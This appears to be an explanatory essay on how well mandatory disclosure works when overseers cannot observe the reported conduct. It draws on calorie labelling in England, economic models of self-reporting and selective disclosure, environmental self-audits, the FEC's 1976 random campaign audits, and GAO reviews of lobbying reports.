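# How well mandatory disclosure works when overseers cannot observe the disclosed conduct

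## What is a disclosure mandate supposed to do, and what can an overseer fail to see?

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to report specified facts about one's own conduct to a regulator, the public, or both. Companies that sell shares report their earnings, factories report the chemicals they release, candidates for office report who gave them money, and restaurant chains print calorie counts on their menus. The earliest example known to Dalley (2007), in *The Use and Misuse of Disclosure as a Regulatory System*, is an English rule of 1360 that stopped fixing the price of fish and instead forbade selling it in secret. According to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Campaign Contributions to Reduce Corruption*, the first US law on reporting campaign money dates from 1910. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 became the model for most later mandates, and newer laws extend the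 duty to companies that train the most capable AI models.

Every disclosure mandate needs an overseer who will act on the report, such as a regulator, voter, investor, court or journalist. The overseer depends on the report because it cannot observe the conduct itself. This creates what economists call moral hazard, in which one side of a bargain may behave differently because the other side cannot watch it. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies, gives the examples of managers who run a company to raise their own incomes and households that grow careless about fire after buying fire insurance. A mandate tries to address the problem by requiring the informed side to disclose what it knows, but the result is usually a self-report, written by a party that has something to hide about its own conduct.

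### The case for disclosure

The best-known argument for disclosure is a line by Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the US Supreme Court: "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants." Brandeis (1913), in *Other People's Money*, was objecting to the fees that investment bankers took for selling companies' shares and bonds. The syndicate that promoted the Steel Trust, for example, received securities that yielded $62.5 million in cash for a few weeks' work. Brandeis wanted every prospectus and advertisement to state the banker's commission in large type, but he did not want the government to cap it. He expected investors to refuse overpriced issues until the fees came down.

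This proposal was easier than it looks because the banker was not the only one with the figures. The company that issued the shares knew how much money it had received, and investors knew what they had paid. Their figures were an independent record, meaning evidence of the same conduct held by someone other than the reporter. A banker who understated a fee therefore risked being contradicted.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld federal requirements to report campaign contributions and named three purposes for them. Disclosure tells voters where a candidate's money comes from, and so which interests the candidate is likely to favor. It deters corruption, because a public that knows a candidate's biggest backers can more easily spot any favors they receive after the election. It also gives officials the data they need to detect violations of the contribution limits.

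That last purpose is hard to achieve through self-reporting, because a campaign that knowingly takes more than the limit has reason to leave the excess out of its reports. Honest reports can still reveal careless violations, as well as donors who exceed the limit by giving to several committees that don't know about each other's contributions. But a determined violator's reports help only if there is another record to compare them with.

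Legislators have their own reasons to like disclosure. To forbid something, Dalley points out, they have to identify the bad behavior and show that it does harm, that the rule will change it, and that the rule's costs do not outweigh its benefits. They have to show much less to impose a duty to disclose, which they can do while still unsure what to regulate, because they leave the judgment to whoever reads the report. Disclosure also lets people carry on as before, so even some habitual opponents of regulation accept it. Dalley adds that regulated industries may have become better at steering lawmakers toward the milder tool. In the United States, the Constitution sometimes favors disclosure too. The *Buckley* court struck down ceilings on campaign spending but kept the reporting duties, which it thought the least restrictive remedy in most applications.

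Disclosure is cheap to enact, but the companies that must collect the data often pay heavily for it. Fung and colleagues conclude that these policies do not work unless someone looks for and punishes missing and false reports. A legislature that chooses disclosure to save money on inspectors may therefore have given up its only means of learning whether the reports are true.

### From conduct to correction

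Dalley's main complaint is that lawmakers seldom explain how the information will change anything. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) try to explain this in *The Political Economy of Transparency* with what they call an action cycle. If we follow the conduct through this cycle, someone first records it, and the reporter passes the record on. The overseer reads and understands the record, then responds by buying elsewhere, voting differently or opening an investigation. The reporter notices the response and changes the conduct because of it.

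A disclosure mandate can change what people do and still fail to achieve its aim. A shopper might respond to nutrition labels by switching to cookies with fewer calories but more saturated fat, which would not lower her risk of heart disease.

Calorie counts on English menus are a good everyday example because researchers have measured almost every step. Since April 2022, food businesses in England with 250 or more employees have had to show the calories in each dish where customers choose it. Errors can arise when a business first works out those figures. Laboratory measurement is expensive, so official guidance also lets a business add up standard values for its ingredients, a method that often ignores how the kitchen cooks them.

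Six months after the rule took effect, 80% of businesses showed calories, up from 21% before, but many of the figures were inaccurate. For *Accuracy of menu calorie labelling in the England out-of-home food sector*, Finlay, Jones and colleagues (2025) had a laboratory burn dishes from 60 outlets in Liverpool and Milton Keynes to measure their energy. For 35% of the 236 items in the main sample, the printed figure was off by more than the 20% that the guidance allows. The share was highest in pubs, at 46%. These errors do not show that businesses were cheating. Menus overstated calories about twice as often as they understated them, whereas a business trying to deceive dieters would understate them, and uneven portions or bad arithmetic would produce the same pattern.

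For disclosure to work, people also have to read the number. *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy* used a survey to compare England with places that had no such law. It found that 25.8% of English adults noticed nutrition information in 2022, up from 19.7% the year before, but only 13.5% used it.

It is harder to tell whether diners changed what they ordered, but the evidence so far suggests they did not. Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy consumed*, questioned 6,578 customers as they left 330 outlets, some before the rule and some after. Customers became more likely to notice the labels and better at guessing the calories in their meals, but they did not buy or eat significantly fewer calories. Kalbus, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing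 following the introduction of England's calorie labelling*, used the purchase records of a panel of about 7,500 people, with smaller outlets in Scotland and Wales as the comparison. They found no evidence of a change either. They estimated a drop of 96 calories per person per week, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 471 to a rise of 280, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

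*Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets* (Essman, Burgoine and colleagues, 2025) compared the online menus of 78 restaurant chains in September 2021 and September 2022. The calorie content of the average item fell 2%, from 445 to 436. Chains had dropped some higher-calorie dishes and added some slightly lower-calorie ones, while the dishes that stayed on the menu hardly changed. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the law caused even this small fall.

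Disclosure worked better for restaurants in Los Angeles County. Under a system adopted in 1997, they must hang a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Fung and colleagues cite research finding that restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, kitchens became cleaner, and fewer people went to the hospital with food-related illness. The grade is easy to understand and customers see it as they decide whether to walk in, so the middle steps of the cycle take almost no effort. The more important difference here is that the restaurant doesn't produce the grade. A health inspector awards it after going through the kitchen with a 100-point checklist that covers things like rodent droppings and unwashed hands. The Los Angeles case is therefore good evidence that published information can change conduct, but it doesn't show whether restaurants would have graded themselves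 honestly.

The steps do not always come in order. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures on their releases came out, presumably because they could guess how the public would react. Some companies had never added up their releases until the law required it, and may have acted on what they learned. In such cases conduct can improve without an overseer doing anything, but someone still has to count the releases accurately.

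### What an overseer may be unable to see

A diner in an English pub can at least see that the menu gives a number, but other overseers have less information.

An overseer may not know that a reportable event happened. Suppose a factory must report injuries, but when a machine crushes a worker's hand, neither the worker nor the employer says anything. The labor inspector receives no reports that month and cannot distinguish it from a month without injuries.

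An overseer may also receive a report but be unable to tell whether it is true, as with the printed calorie counts. Fung and colleagues describe another example in toxic chemical reporting, where the law lets companies choose among several ways of estimating their releases. When some companies changed methods, their reported pollution dropped suddenly, though their actual pollution had not necessarily fallen.

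A report can also be incomplete even though every line in it is true. Leaving out something that the law required is an omission, which is generally harder to catch than a falsehood because a false statement at least gives the overseer a claim to check. Omission differs from silence that the law permits. For example, US campaign filings may accurately list a group called Americas PAC as the source of some money, but voters still do not learn who paid because, as the Transparency Policy Project explains, the law did not require the names of the original donors. Displacement occurs when people move their conduct into a form or channel that the mandate does not cover. The *Buckley* court already knew of donors who had avoided earlier disclosure rules by rerouting their support.

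Finally, the reporter may not know what happened. Medical errors in hospitals usually occur with few people present, and Fung and colleagues note that patients, nurses and even doctors may be unaware of them. Penalties for lying don't solve this problem, and they might discourage hospitals from investigating, since a hospital that doesn't know about an error can't lie about it.

These problems need different remedies. Testing a sample of reports can reveal false ones, but to find events that nobody reported, the overseer needs a source outside the report, such as a victim, a bank or a sensor. If the reporter doesn't know what happened, the law has to require measurement before it requires disclosure. Even a reporter who knows the facts will disclose them truthfully only if the likely consequences of being caught outweigh the gain from hiding them.

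### Who gets the report, and what an audit examines

Some mandates require reports to the public, and others require confidential reports to a regulator. Early American factory laws made employers disclose their injury rates only to the government, not to the workers at risk. Brandeis wrote that filing the facts with an official would be almost as useless as a food law under which manufacturers sent their lists of ingredients to a government department and left them off the label. He thought this mistake partly explained why an earlier British law on investors' prospectuses had failed.

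Brandeis's argument is strongest where the public can act on the facts, as investors can by withholding their money. A regulator may be better placed when the material is technical or contains trade secrets that a company would fight to keep private. Publicity can also hurt people. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Buckley* that naming contributors may expose some of them to harassment or retaliation. But confidentiality has a drawback besides the one that bothered Brandeis. The employee, competitor or injured customer who would have recognized a false statement never reads it, so the regulator loses the help of the people most likely to hold an independent record. Outsiders also can't tell whether the regulator did anything with the report.

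Whoever receives the report may want an audit, in which someone else checks whether the report is true and complete. What the auditor looks at matters a great deal. An audit of documents compares the report with the reporter's own papers, and can find missing forms, sums that don't add up, and statements that contradict each other. An audit of conduct examines the reported conduct directly, as the inspector in Los Angeles does.

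Local officers enforce the English calorie rules mostly by checking that the labels are present and that the business used an acceptable method to calculate them. The guidance doesn't tell them to test the food. Finlay and colleagues ran a small test of whether a careful reader could spot inaccurate labels without a laboratory. Two researchers, one a trained nutritionist, picked the item on each outlet's menu whose calorie count looked most likely to be wrong. A laboratory then measured 59 of these items and found them about as accurate as the others. An officer who asked to see the chain's calculations might have caught an arithmetic error, but the calculations assume a recipe and a portion size, and only examining the served food can show whether the kitchen followed them.

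## When does it pay to report truthfully?

A company finds that it has broken a safety rule, and the law requires it to report the violation. It will certainly be penalized if it reports. If it stays silent, it will probably avoid any penalty, but it will face a larger one if the overseer finds out. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) modeled this choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, and their model applies to a polluting factory as well as to a driver who has hit a parked car.

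### The price of silence

Let R be the certain cost of reporting, S the penalty for a violation that the company hid, and p the detection probability, here the chance that the overseer finds the hidden violation. If the company cares only about what it will pay on average, silence costs it p times S. It will therefore report if and only if

R ≤ p × S

If reporting costs a company $1 million and the penalty for silence is $5 million, the probability of being penalized, p, must be at least 20% for reporting to be worthwhile. At 25%, silence costs $1.25 million on average, so the company saves money by reporting. At 10%, silence costs only $500,000 on average, so the company keeps quiet.

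In the model, R is a fine that the overseer can set. A real company that confesses may also face lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, and the overseer has little control over those.

A discount for confession need not lead more companies to break the rule. A company deciding whether to break it compares its gain with the smaller of two costs: the reduced penalty for confessing, R, or the expected penalty for staying silent, p × S. If the overseer sets R equal to p × S, breaking the rule costs as much as it did when nobody could confess, so the same companies break it. The overseer no longer has to inspect the companies that confess, and those companies face a fixed penalty instead of a chance of a larger one, which benefits them if they dislike risk.

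Under the best scheme in the model, every violator confesses, so the inspectors visit only innocent companies and never catch anyone. They still have to make the visits, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to confess. When Kaplow and Shavell allow for violations of differing seriousness, companies that report no violation face the highest chance of inspection, and those that confess to the worst ones face none. An overseer with a small staff would therefore encourage honest reporting more by inspecting companies that report no violation than by following up confessions.

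Inspectors also make mistakes. If they clear half of the guilty companies they examine, they would have to inspect 40% of silent companies in the example above, instead of 20%. An audit of documents may hardly raise p, since an event missing from a company's report can also be missing from its papers.

If S stays at $5 million and the detection probability p falls to 5%, reporting is worthwhile only if it costs no more than $250,000. At 1%, the limit is $50,000. The overseer could raise the penalty, but if reporting costs $1 million, S would have to be $100 million to make it worthwhile at 1%. A violator can't pay more than it owns, and a statute may set a lower cap, as California's law on frontier AI developers does. When p reaches zero, no penalty is large enough. Even complete immunity from fines wouldn't make reporting worthwhile, because a company that confesses still has to deal with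 its customers and its victims' lawyers, which it could avoid by saying nothing.

Leniency also can't replace detection as a deterrent. Suppose p is 1% and the overseer cuts the cost of reporting to $50,000. Violators now confess, but any company that stands to gain more than $50,000 from breaking the rule will break it and pay. The overseer gets accurate reports but barely deters the conduct. Those reports can still be worth having when the information itself is valuable, as when early word of a toxic spill helps to limit the damage.

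Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why real violators often stay silent. They thought the discount for confession was often too small. Some violators underestimate the risk of being caught, or don't know that they have broken a rule, like a firm unaware that one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance. Others know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught.

These last violators are the biggest problem for an overseer who can't see the conduct. Suppose half of all violators face a 40% chance of detection and half face 5%. Only those facing 40% will confess, even though the average chance of 22.5% looks high enough in the example. The reports then describe the violations the overseer was most likely to find anyway.

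A confession is also more useful to an overseer who already knows that a violation has occurred. Police who are looking for a burglar can call off the search once the right person confesses. Kaplow and Shavell would therefore give a large reduction in punishment to someone who confesses early, when the police have little evidence, and a small one to someone who confesses later. But when an overseer doesn't know which companies have broken a rule, one company's confession doesn't show whether the others are innocent.

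### What a clean report is worth

How much an overseer learns when a company reports no violation depends on how many violators confess. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies have broken the rule and that no innocent company confesses. If 90% of the violators confess, 10 of the 910 companies with clean reports are guilty, or about 1.1%. If only 20% confess, 80 of 980 are guilty, or about 8.2%. In the second case, the overseer learns very little from a clean report, because it would have put the chance of a violation at 10% before reading it.

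In general, if v is the share of companies that broke the rule and c is the share of violators that confess, the chance is

v(1 − c) / (1 − vc)

The overseer knows neither v nor c. It sees only the number of confessions, which depends on v times c. If 20 of 1,000 companies confess, the overseer cannot tell whether only those 20 broke the rule, in which case every clean report is true, or whether 100 broke it and 80 are hiding it.

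To tell a high confession rate from a low one, someone has to examine a random sample of the companies with clean reports, using a method that would detect any violation. With 100 violators in all, a sample of 100 clean reports would turn up about one violator if 90% had confessed, and about eight if 20% had.

### Reading silence as bad news

Around 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, and separately Paul Milgrom, argued that a mandate may be unnecessary when companies can prove what they disclose, because readers' suspicion of silence can push companies to reveal the truth.

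Suppose equal numbers of companies have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each company knows its score and can prove it at no cost. If they all keep quiet, customers assume each has the average score of 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 do better by publishing. The average among the silent companies is then 2, so companies with a 3 publish as well. That lowers the average to 1.5, and companies with a 2 publish too. Only companies with a 1 stay silent, so customers can infer that any silent company has a score of 1.

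Economists call this unraveling. Where it works, a mandate is unnecessary. It could also make a weakly enforced mandate effective, because suspicious readers would punish an omission that no inspector could find.

The argument depends on everyone knowing that each company has a score. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in a 1985 model. Some companies have nothing to disclose and can't prove it, so a company with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them. Suppose 40 of 100 companies never tested their safety, and the other 60 are split evenly among the five scores. Customers would give a company a 3 if they knew it was untested. Companies with a 1 or 2 now stay silent, because customers can't tell them apart from the untested companies and judge all 64 by their average of about 2.4. Companies with a 3 or more still publish.

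Withholding is especially hard to detect when companies must report accidents and violations. A company with a good test score can prove it by producing the test, but a company that had no accidents can't prove that by filing no report, since a company that hid one would do the same. The same problem arises when companies must publish test results but nobody outside knows which tests they ran. Requiring companies to run a specified test works better, because a missing result then proves a breach.

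Readers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game where senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers, who had to act either way. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An overseer who can't observe the conduct rarely gets that feedback, because nobody later reveals what a silent company withheld.

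Feedback may not be enough anyway. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 414 students. In each round, a sender saw the color of an urn, red or yellow, and some lettered balls from it. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one, and the percentages were reversed for balls marked D. The receiver saw only the balls the sender chose to show, and guessed the chance that the urn was red. Receivers did better with accurate guesses, while senders earned more the higher the guess, whatever the urn's color.

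When senders had one ball, which they could show or hide, they showed it 66% of the time. Receivers who saw nothing overestimated the chance of red by about 10 percentage points, compared with 5 when they saw the ball. These figures come from the last 15 of 30 rounds. Everyone learned the true color and the sender's balls after each round, so by then the players had had plenty of feedback.

Forcing senders to show their ball would stop them from hiding it, but Farina and colleagues found a bigger problem when senders had more balls than they could show. When senders had 50 balls and could show only one, they showed a ball almost every time, and usually a flattering one, so requiring them to show one would have changed almost nothing. Receivers became more skeptical. When they saw an A, they put the chance of red at 64% on average, down from 82% when the sender had only one ball. But across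 all messages, they still overestimated the chance of red by about 10 percentage points. When senders could show three balls, the correlation between the true color and the receiver's guess was 0.59 if they had only three, and 0.15 if they picked from 50.

These receivers at least knew how many balls the sender had. People reading a company's test results seldom know how many other tests the company ran, so their errors could well be larger. Farina and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce a ban on selecting evidence, because selection is harder to detect than silence. A mandate can limit this selection by naming the tests whose results a company must publish, but the overseer then needs a way to tell whether the company ran a test several times and reported only the best result.

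Some senders were more honest than their pay encouraged them to be. In the one-ball game, Farina and colleagues classed 18% of senders as averse to deception. When the urn was yellow, these senders tended to hold back a good ball instead of misleading the receiver with it. Their silence gave the receiver information that compulsory disclosure would remove. The estimated loss is small, with the correlation between the urn's color and an ideal reader's guess dropping from 0.46 to 0.44.

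### Why a company may choose not to look

Companies often don't know whether they have broken a rule. The oil company Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at just four sites in Texas (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000, *Environmental Self-Auditing*). To find out whether it complies, a company has to investigate itself, and the regulator may then use the findings against it.

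During a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state's health department would never have known about the emissions without the company's review, but it sought more than $1 million in fines after Coors disclosed the results.

Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that an investigation makes the regulator more likely to find a problem, since it leaves a paper trail and may prompt whistleblowers to come forward. Suppose a plant is causing $2 million of harm, and the regulator has a 30% chance of detecting it if the company has investigated and a 15% chance if it has not. The regulator wants a company that knows about the harm to take all of it into account, so it sets the fine at $6.67 million, which makes that company's expected fine $2 million. But a company that has not investigated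 faces an expected fine of only $1 million.

If the problem would cost $1.5 million to fix, society gains $500,000 when the company finds and fixes it, but the company loses $500,000 because it spends $1.5 million to avoid an expected fine of $1 million. If the repair would cost $5 million, a company that investigates will leave the problem unfixed, and its expected fine will rise from $1 million to $2 million. Either way, the company saves money by not investigating, even before counting the cost of the investigation. People debating the issue publicly had concentrated on the extra fines and overlooked the repairs that are lost when companies don't investigate.

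By 2000, 21 American states already had some form of privilege that kept self-audits out of evidence. Under a 1995 policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waived the part of a fine based on the violation's gravity if a company found the violation through a systematic audit, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. The waiver did not cover repeated violations or serious harm.

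Pfaff and Sanchirico would instead reward a company for looking for problems, whether or not it fixes what it finds. In the example, the fine would be $6.67 million for a company that has investigated and $13.33 million for one that has not. The expected fine is then $2 million for both, so looking no longer makes a company worse off, and the company gains if it finds problems it can fix cheaply. Because the regulator usually can't see how hard a company has looked, the article proposes three observable substitutes.

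One is how the regulator found the violation. Suppose it finds a revealing document in 70% of detections at companies that have investigated, but in only 20% at companies that have not. The regulator could charge $2.67 million when it finds such a document and $16 million when it doesn't, which again makes the expected fine $2 million for every company. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the expected fines are equal only if it is one and one-third times the harm.) A company would then pay less when inspectors found proof that it had studied the problem, which might be hard to defend in public. The regulator would also need good statistics on how it detects violations at each kind of company.

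Another substitute is disclosure. The regulator could fine a company $2 million for a harm that the company discloses and $13.33 million for one that the regulator has to find itself. A company that has investigated would then disclose, because the expected fine for silence would be $4 million. This is the condition R ≤ p × S again, but it assumes that disclosures are truthful. Pfaff and Sanchirico worry that companies would confess to minor problems to draw attention away from serious ones. Companies that had never investigated might even invent a moderate problem for the same purpose.

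They also expect disclosure to save less on inspections than Kaplow and Shavell's model implies. The regulator has to stay ready to inspect, and it will have to carry out some inspections because companies that haven't checked their own conduct have nothing to disclose.

Finally, the regulator could add a surcharge for any harm that the company would have fixed if it had known about it. A company that investigates will find and fix such harms, so it never pays the surcharge. Pfaff and Sanchirico call this inverse negligence. The surcharge penalizes companies for not knowing about a harm, whereas criminal law usually punishes people more severely if they knew. To apply the surcharge, the regulator has to know roughly what each kind of harm costs to repair.

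All of these schemes require an estimate of how much an investigation raises the chance of detection. Pfaff and Sanchirico are fairly optimistic about getting one, since companies are the ones complaining about the effect and the EPA can ask them for figures. Optimism is less justified for conduct that leaves no trace outside the company. If the regulator cannot detect a problem at a company that hasn't investigated, no fine can give that company a reason to do so.

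### When stricter enforcement means fewer reports

Tougher enforcement brings in more reports if the overseer raises only p or S, but many tougher rules also raise R. The company in the earlier example would pay $1 million if it reported a violation and $5 million if it were caught hiding one. If p is 25%, silence costs $1.25 million on average, so the company reports. The legislature then adds $500,000 to the penalty for the violation itself, which the company owes whether it reports the violation or is caught hiding it. Reporting now costs $1.5 million, while silence costs 25% of $5.5 million, or $1.375 million, on average, so the company stops reporting. Each dollar added to the penalty raises the cost of reporting by a dollar but the expected cost of silence by only 25 cents. Prosecutors also raise R when they treat a disclosure as a ready-made case, as Coors thought Colorado had done.

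Higher fines can also discourage companies from investigating. In the example with the $5 million repair, ignorance saves the company $1 million in expected fines, and doubling the fine raises that saving to $2 million. With the $1.5 million repair, doubling the fine makes the problem worth finding, because ignorance then costs the company $2 million. The effect of a higher fine therefore depends on what companies expect to find, and those that suspect a problem too expensive to fix become the most reluctant to look. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen raised a related concern in 1994 about holding companies criminally liable for their employees' crimes, since a company that monitors its staff may collect evidence against itself.

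Reports can also become rarer because fewer companies break the rule. This happens if the overseer raises p and lets R rise with it, since fewer companies will then find a violation worthwhile. An overseer who only counts reports can't distinguish this drop from growing concealment.

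## Has disclosure reduced corruption and hidden influence in politics?

An overseer can estimate how many clean reports are false by examining a random sample. Federal regulators have done this with congressional campaigns only once. After the November 1976 elections, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), a new agency that enforces the campaign finance laws, used a computer to draw 10% of the seats in the House of Representatives and audited the campaigns for them. *Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance* (2019), an essay in The Regulatory Review by the legal scholar Abby Wood and the political scientist Christian Grose, reports that 43% of the audits uncovered violations.

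### The random audits of 1976

Some of the FEC's auditors had come from what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, where they had always audited every Senate campaign. The House had too many races for that, so they settled on a tenth of the seats. They drew the seats at random because they thought this the fairest method, not because they wanted to run an experiment. Wood and Grose note in *Transparency and the Federal Election Commission* that the agency adopted the policy only in November 1976, too late for candidates to run cleaner campaigns in response. The 43% therefore describes campaigns that had to disclose but had no warning of a random audit.

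These campaigns had to report their contributions and spending, but the audits found problems that some of them had kept out of their reports. Kredell's account of a 2017 talk by Wood and Grose mentions hidden records, misstatements, and illegal or excessive contributions. A careful reader of the reports might have spotted an excessive contribution if the campaign had listed it honestly, but could not have found a transaction that was missing.

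The FEC's audit report on one House campaign from that period, the Ward for Congress Committee, illustrates how much a reader could learn from the filings alone. The committee reported no money at the start, receipts of $134,865.41, spending of $132,589.20 and a closing balance of minus $1,546.16, but those receipts and spending would leave a surplus of $2,276.21. Anyone with the filing could notice the mismatch, but they couldn't tell which number was wrong or whether the committee had left something out. An auditor can ask for bank statements, which the bank produces independently of the committee.

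The 43% shouldn't be read as the share of campaigns that lied, because the rules were brand new and some violations may have been bad bookkeeping. Wood and Grose treat missing transactions as evidence of a badly managed campaign, and illegal contributions as evidence about the candidate's integrity as well. The figure could also be too low, since auditors might miss cash that never went through the campaign's account.

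The FEC published its audit findings, most of them in 1978, giving voters information that candidates had little reason to volunteer. Grose and Wood (2021), in *Campaign Finance Transparency Affects Legislators’ Election Outcomes and Behavior*, found that audited members were more likely to retire than other members and faced closer races when they ran again. The pattern was stronger among those whose audits had revealed violations. Many unaudited members had presumably broken the rules too, but nobody had exposed them. Because the audited seats were chosen at random, the audits are a good explanation for the difference between audited and unaudited members.

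How many votes candidates lost because of a violation is much less certain. Wood and Grose put the loss at about 5 percentage points in a 2018 article for the political science site Good Authority, while the range given in the talk a year earlier was 7.75 to 14.5 percent. In an even earlier report on the project, audited candidates did better than others regardless of what the audit found. The 2021 article supersedes these working figures, but they varied enough to be a reason not to rely on any one of them. A tenth of the House is only about 43 members, so fewer than 20 had violations to expose, and a few unusual races could shift the average.

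The estimate may also mix the effect of a revealed violation with other effects of the audit. Researchers using such a design usually isolate the effect of a revealed violation by assuming that the random draw affected votes only by exposing violations. But Wood and Grose also found that audited members as a whole took one more trip home to their districts on average, and those with violations took three more. Wood and Grose suspect that members with clean audits feared voters would take the audit itself as a sign of guilt. If some voters did, or if the extra trips won votes back, the assumption is wrong.

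The FEC had made that misunderstanding more likely by refusing to say which seats it had drawn, though it did tell journalists that the audits were routine. The names came out only with the results, in most cases months later. Members of Congress complained at oversight hearings and questioned whether the draw had been random. Congress controlled the FEC's budget and ended the funding. California's campaign regulator, which still audits at random, holds its draws in public and lists the selections on its website.

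The FEC audits a candidate's committee when it appears to have fallen short of certain compliance thresholds, according to the agency's *Authorized Committee Audit Reports*, which lists six such committees for the 2020 elections. This saves effort, but it directs auditors toward campaigns that already appear noncompliant. In Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting, the overseer instead inspects most often where nobody has admitted anything. Tennessee's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, comes closer to this by requiring random audits of about 4% of candidates for the state legislature.

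Random audits may also affect how likely politicians think they are to be caught. CREW's *How to keep campaigns honest by improving enforcement agencies* describes a survey of state legislators by two academics and two staff members of CREW, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter ethics rules. Among legislators who had experienced a random audit, 22% rated their state's agency "very effective" at detecting violations, compared with 6% of those who had not. States that audit at random may differ in other ways, so the audits may not explain the whole gap.

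The same survey asked about violations that nobody had caught. Few legislators would admit to knowing of one, so the researchers used a list experiment. One group gets a list of harmless statements and says only how many are true, while a second group does the same with the embarrassing statement added to the list. The difference between the average counts is the share of people for whom the added statement is true. By this measure, nearly a third of legislators personally knew of an intentional violation that had gone undetected, in their own campaign or someone else's. This suggests that filings leave a good deal out, although it doesn't measure the share of campaigns that cheat, because many legislators could have the same case in mind.

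### Two kinds of check under one lobbying law

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires people paid to lobby the US government to report their activities quarterly and their political contributions twice a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) checks a random sample of these reports every year, and it can check some items much better than others. Because the filers, penalties and auditors are the same for every item, the law is a convenient test of how much it matters to have an independent record to check reports against.

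GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) compared 160 contribution reports with the FEC's database of political donations. Fourteen reports omitted at least one contribution, including four from filers who had reported none. The GAO estimates that 7% of all contribution reports have such an omission, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. All 14 filers amended their reports after the GAO pointed out the omissions, though one amendment was still incomplete.

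The FEC's database depends on what campaigns and other committees report about the money they receive, not on what lobbyists report. A lobbyist who forgets or hides a donation may therefore be contradicted by the recipient's report, but a donation that both sides leave out won't appear in the database.

The quarterly activity reports have no such counterpart. The GAO interviewed the lobbyists behind 101 of them and asked for supporting documents. It estimates that 94% of reports with at least $5,000 in income or expenses had documents to confirm the amount. In about 2% of these reports, the amount differed from the lobbyist's own documents by $10,000 or more.

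| Item in the report | What the GAO compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Political contributions | FEC database | 7% of reports omitted at least one |
| Lobbyists' past government jobs | Firms' websites and LegiStorm, a database | 22% of reports may have left some out |
| Lobbyists' criminal convictions | Criminal background records | No omissions found among 247 people |
| Income or expenses | Lobbyists' own documents | 94% of reports had support |
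| Names of those who lobbied | Lobbyists' own documents | 80% had support for every name |

The 94% is good evidence that most lobbyists don't make up their figures or copy them carelessly, but it is little evidence that the figures are complete. Suppose a client pays a lobbying firm $60,000 in two installments, and the firm reports $40,000 and shows the GAO an invoice for $40,000. The report would pass, because the auditors would have to ask the client or the bank to catch the missing $20,000.

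The other 6% of reports don't necessarily contain violations either. The law doesn't require lobbyists to keep supporting documents, although congressional guidance recommends keeping them for six years. A lobbyist who reports honestly but keeps poor records therefore does worse on this test than one who hides a payment by leaving it out of both the report and the files.

The GAO states a larger limitation of its review in a footnote. The law does not require the agency to look for lobbyists who never registered, or to determine whether filers reported all their lobbying and contributions. Its sample includes only people who filed. The 7% and 94% figures don't show that lobbyists are more honest about their income than about their donations, because the GAO had a way to find missing donations but no comparable way to find missing income.

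Enforcement also starts with registration. When a registered lobbyist fails to file, congressional officials can notice the gap and refer the case to the US Attorney's Office in Washington. That office received 12,391 referrals for 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 about 46% had ended with the lobbyist filing. Many of the rest concern people who no longer lobby for the firm in question. The office reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist in 2025. Someone who never registers doesn't show up as late, so officials can't refer them this way.

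The prospect of a review has some effect even when reviewers can examine only documents. Lobbyists amended nine of the 101 activity reports in the sample, including three after they learned of the review but before they were interviewed.

### Whether corruption fell

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld disclosure in *Buckley* partly because it expected publicity to deter corruption, but researchers have had trouble testing whether it does.

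The most direct test compares American states, which have changed their campaign finance laws at different times. *Do State Campaign Finance Reforms Reduce Public Corruption?*, a study from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, used counts of corruption cases against state officials in every state from 1986 through 2010 to test whether cases became rarer after reform. Because scandals can prompt reforms and so make reform appear linked to more corruption, the study also examined the trend before each reform. To account for differences in prosecutors' effort, it used convictions of federal officials in the same state as a measure of that effort. Three statistical models gave similar results, and none showed that reform reduced either convictions or new cases.

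This is a serious challenge to claims of large benefits, but it is weaker evidence against disclosure in particular. "Reform" in the study covers campaign finance laws in general, including contribution limits as well as reporting duties. Convictions of state officials are also rare, and about 60% of the yearly state totals are zero, so a modest effect would be hard to see.

Convictions are also a flawed measure of a law that is meant to help catch people. Suppose that officials in a state make 10 corrupt deals a year and prosecutors win convictions in 20% of them. A disclosure law then deters two of the deals and helps prosecutors win convictions in 25% of the remaining eight. Convictions stay at two a year, even though corruption has fallen by a fifth. If the law exposed more deals without deterring any, convictions would rise, and the law would seem to have increased corruption.

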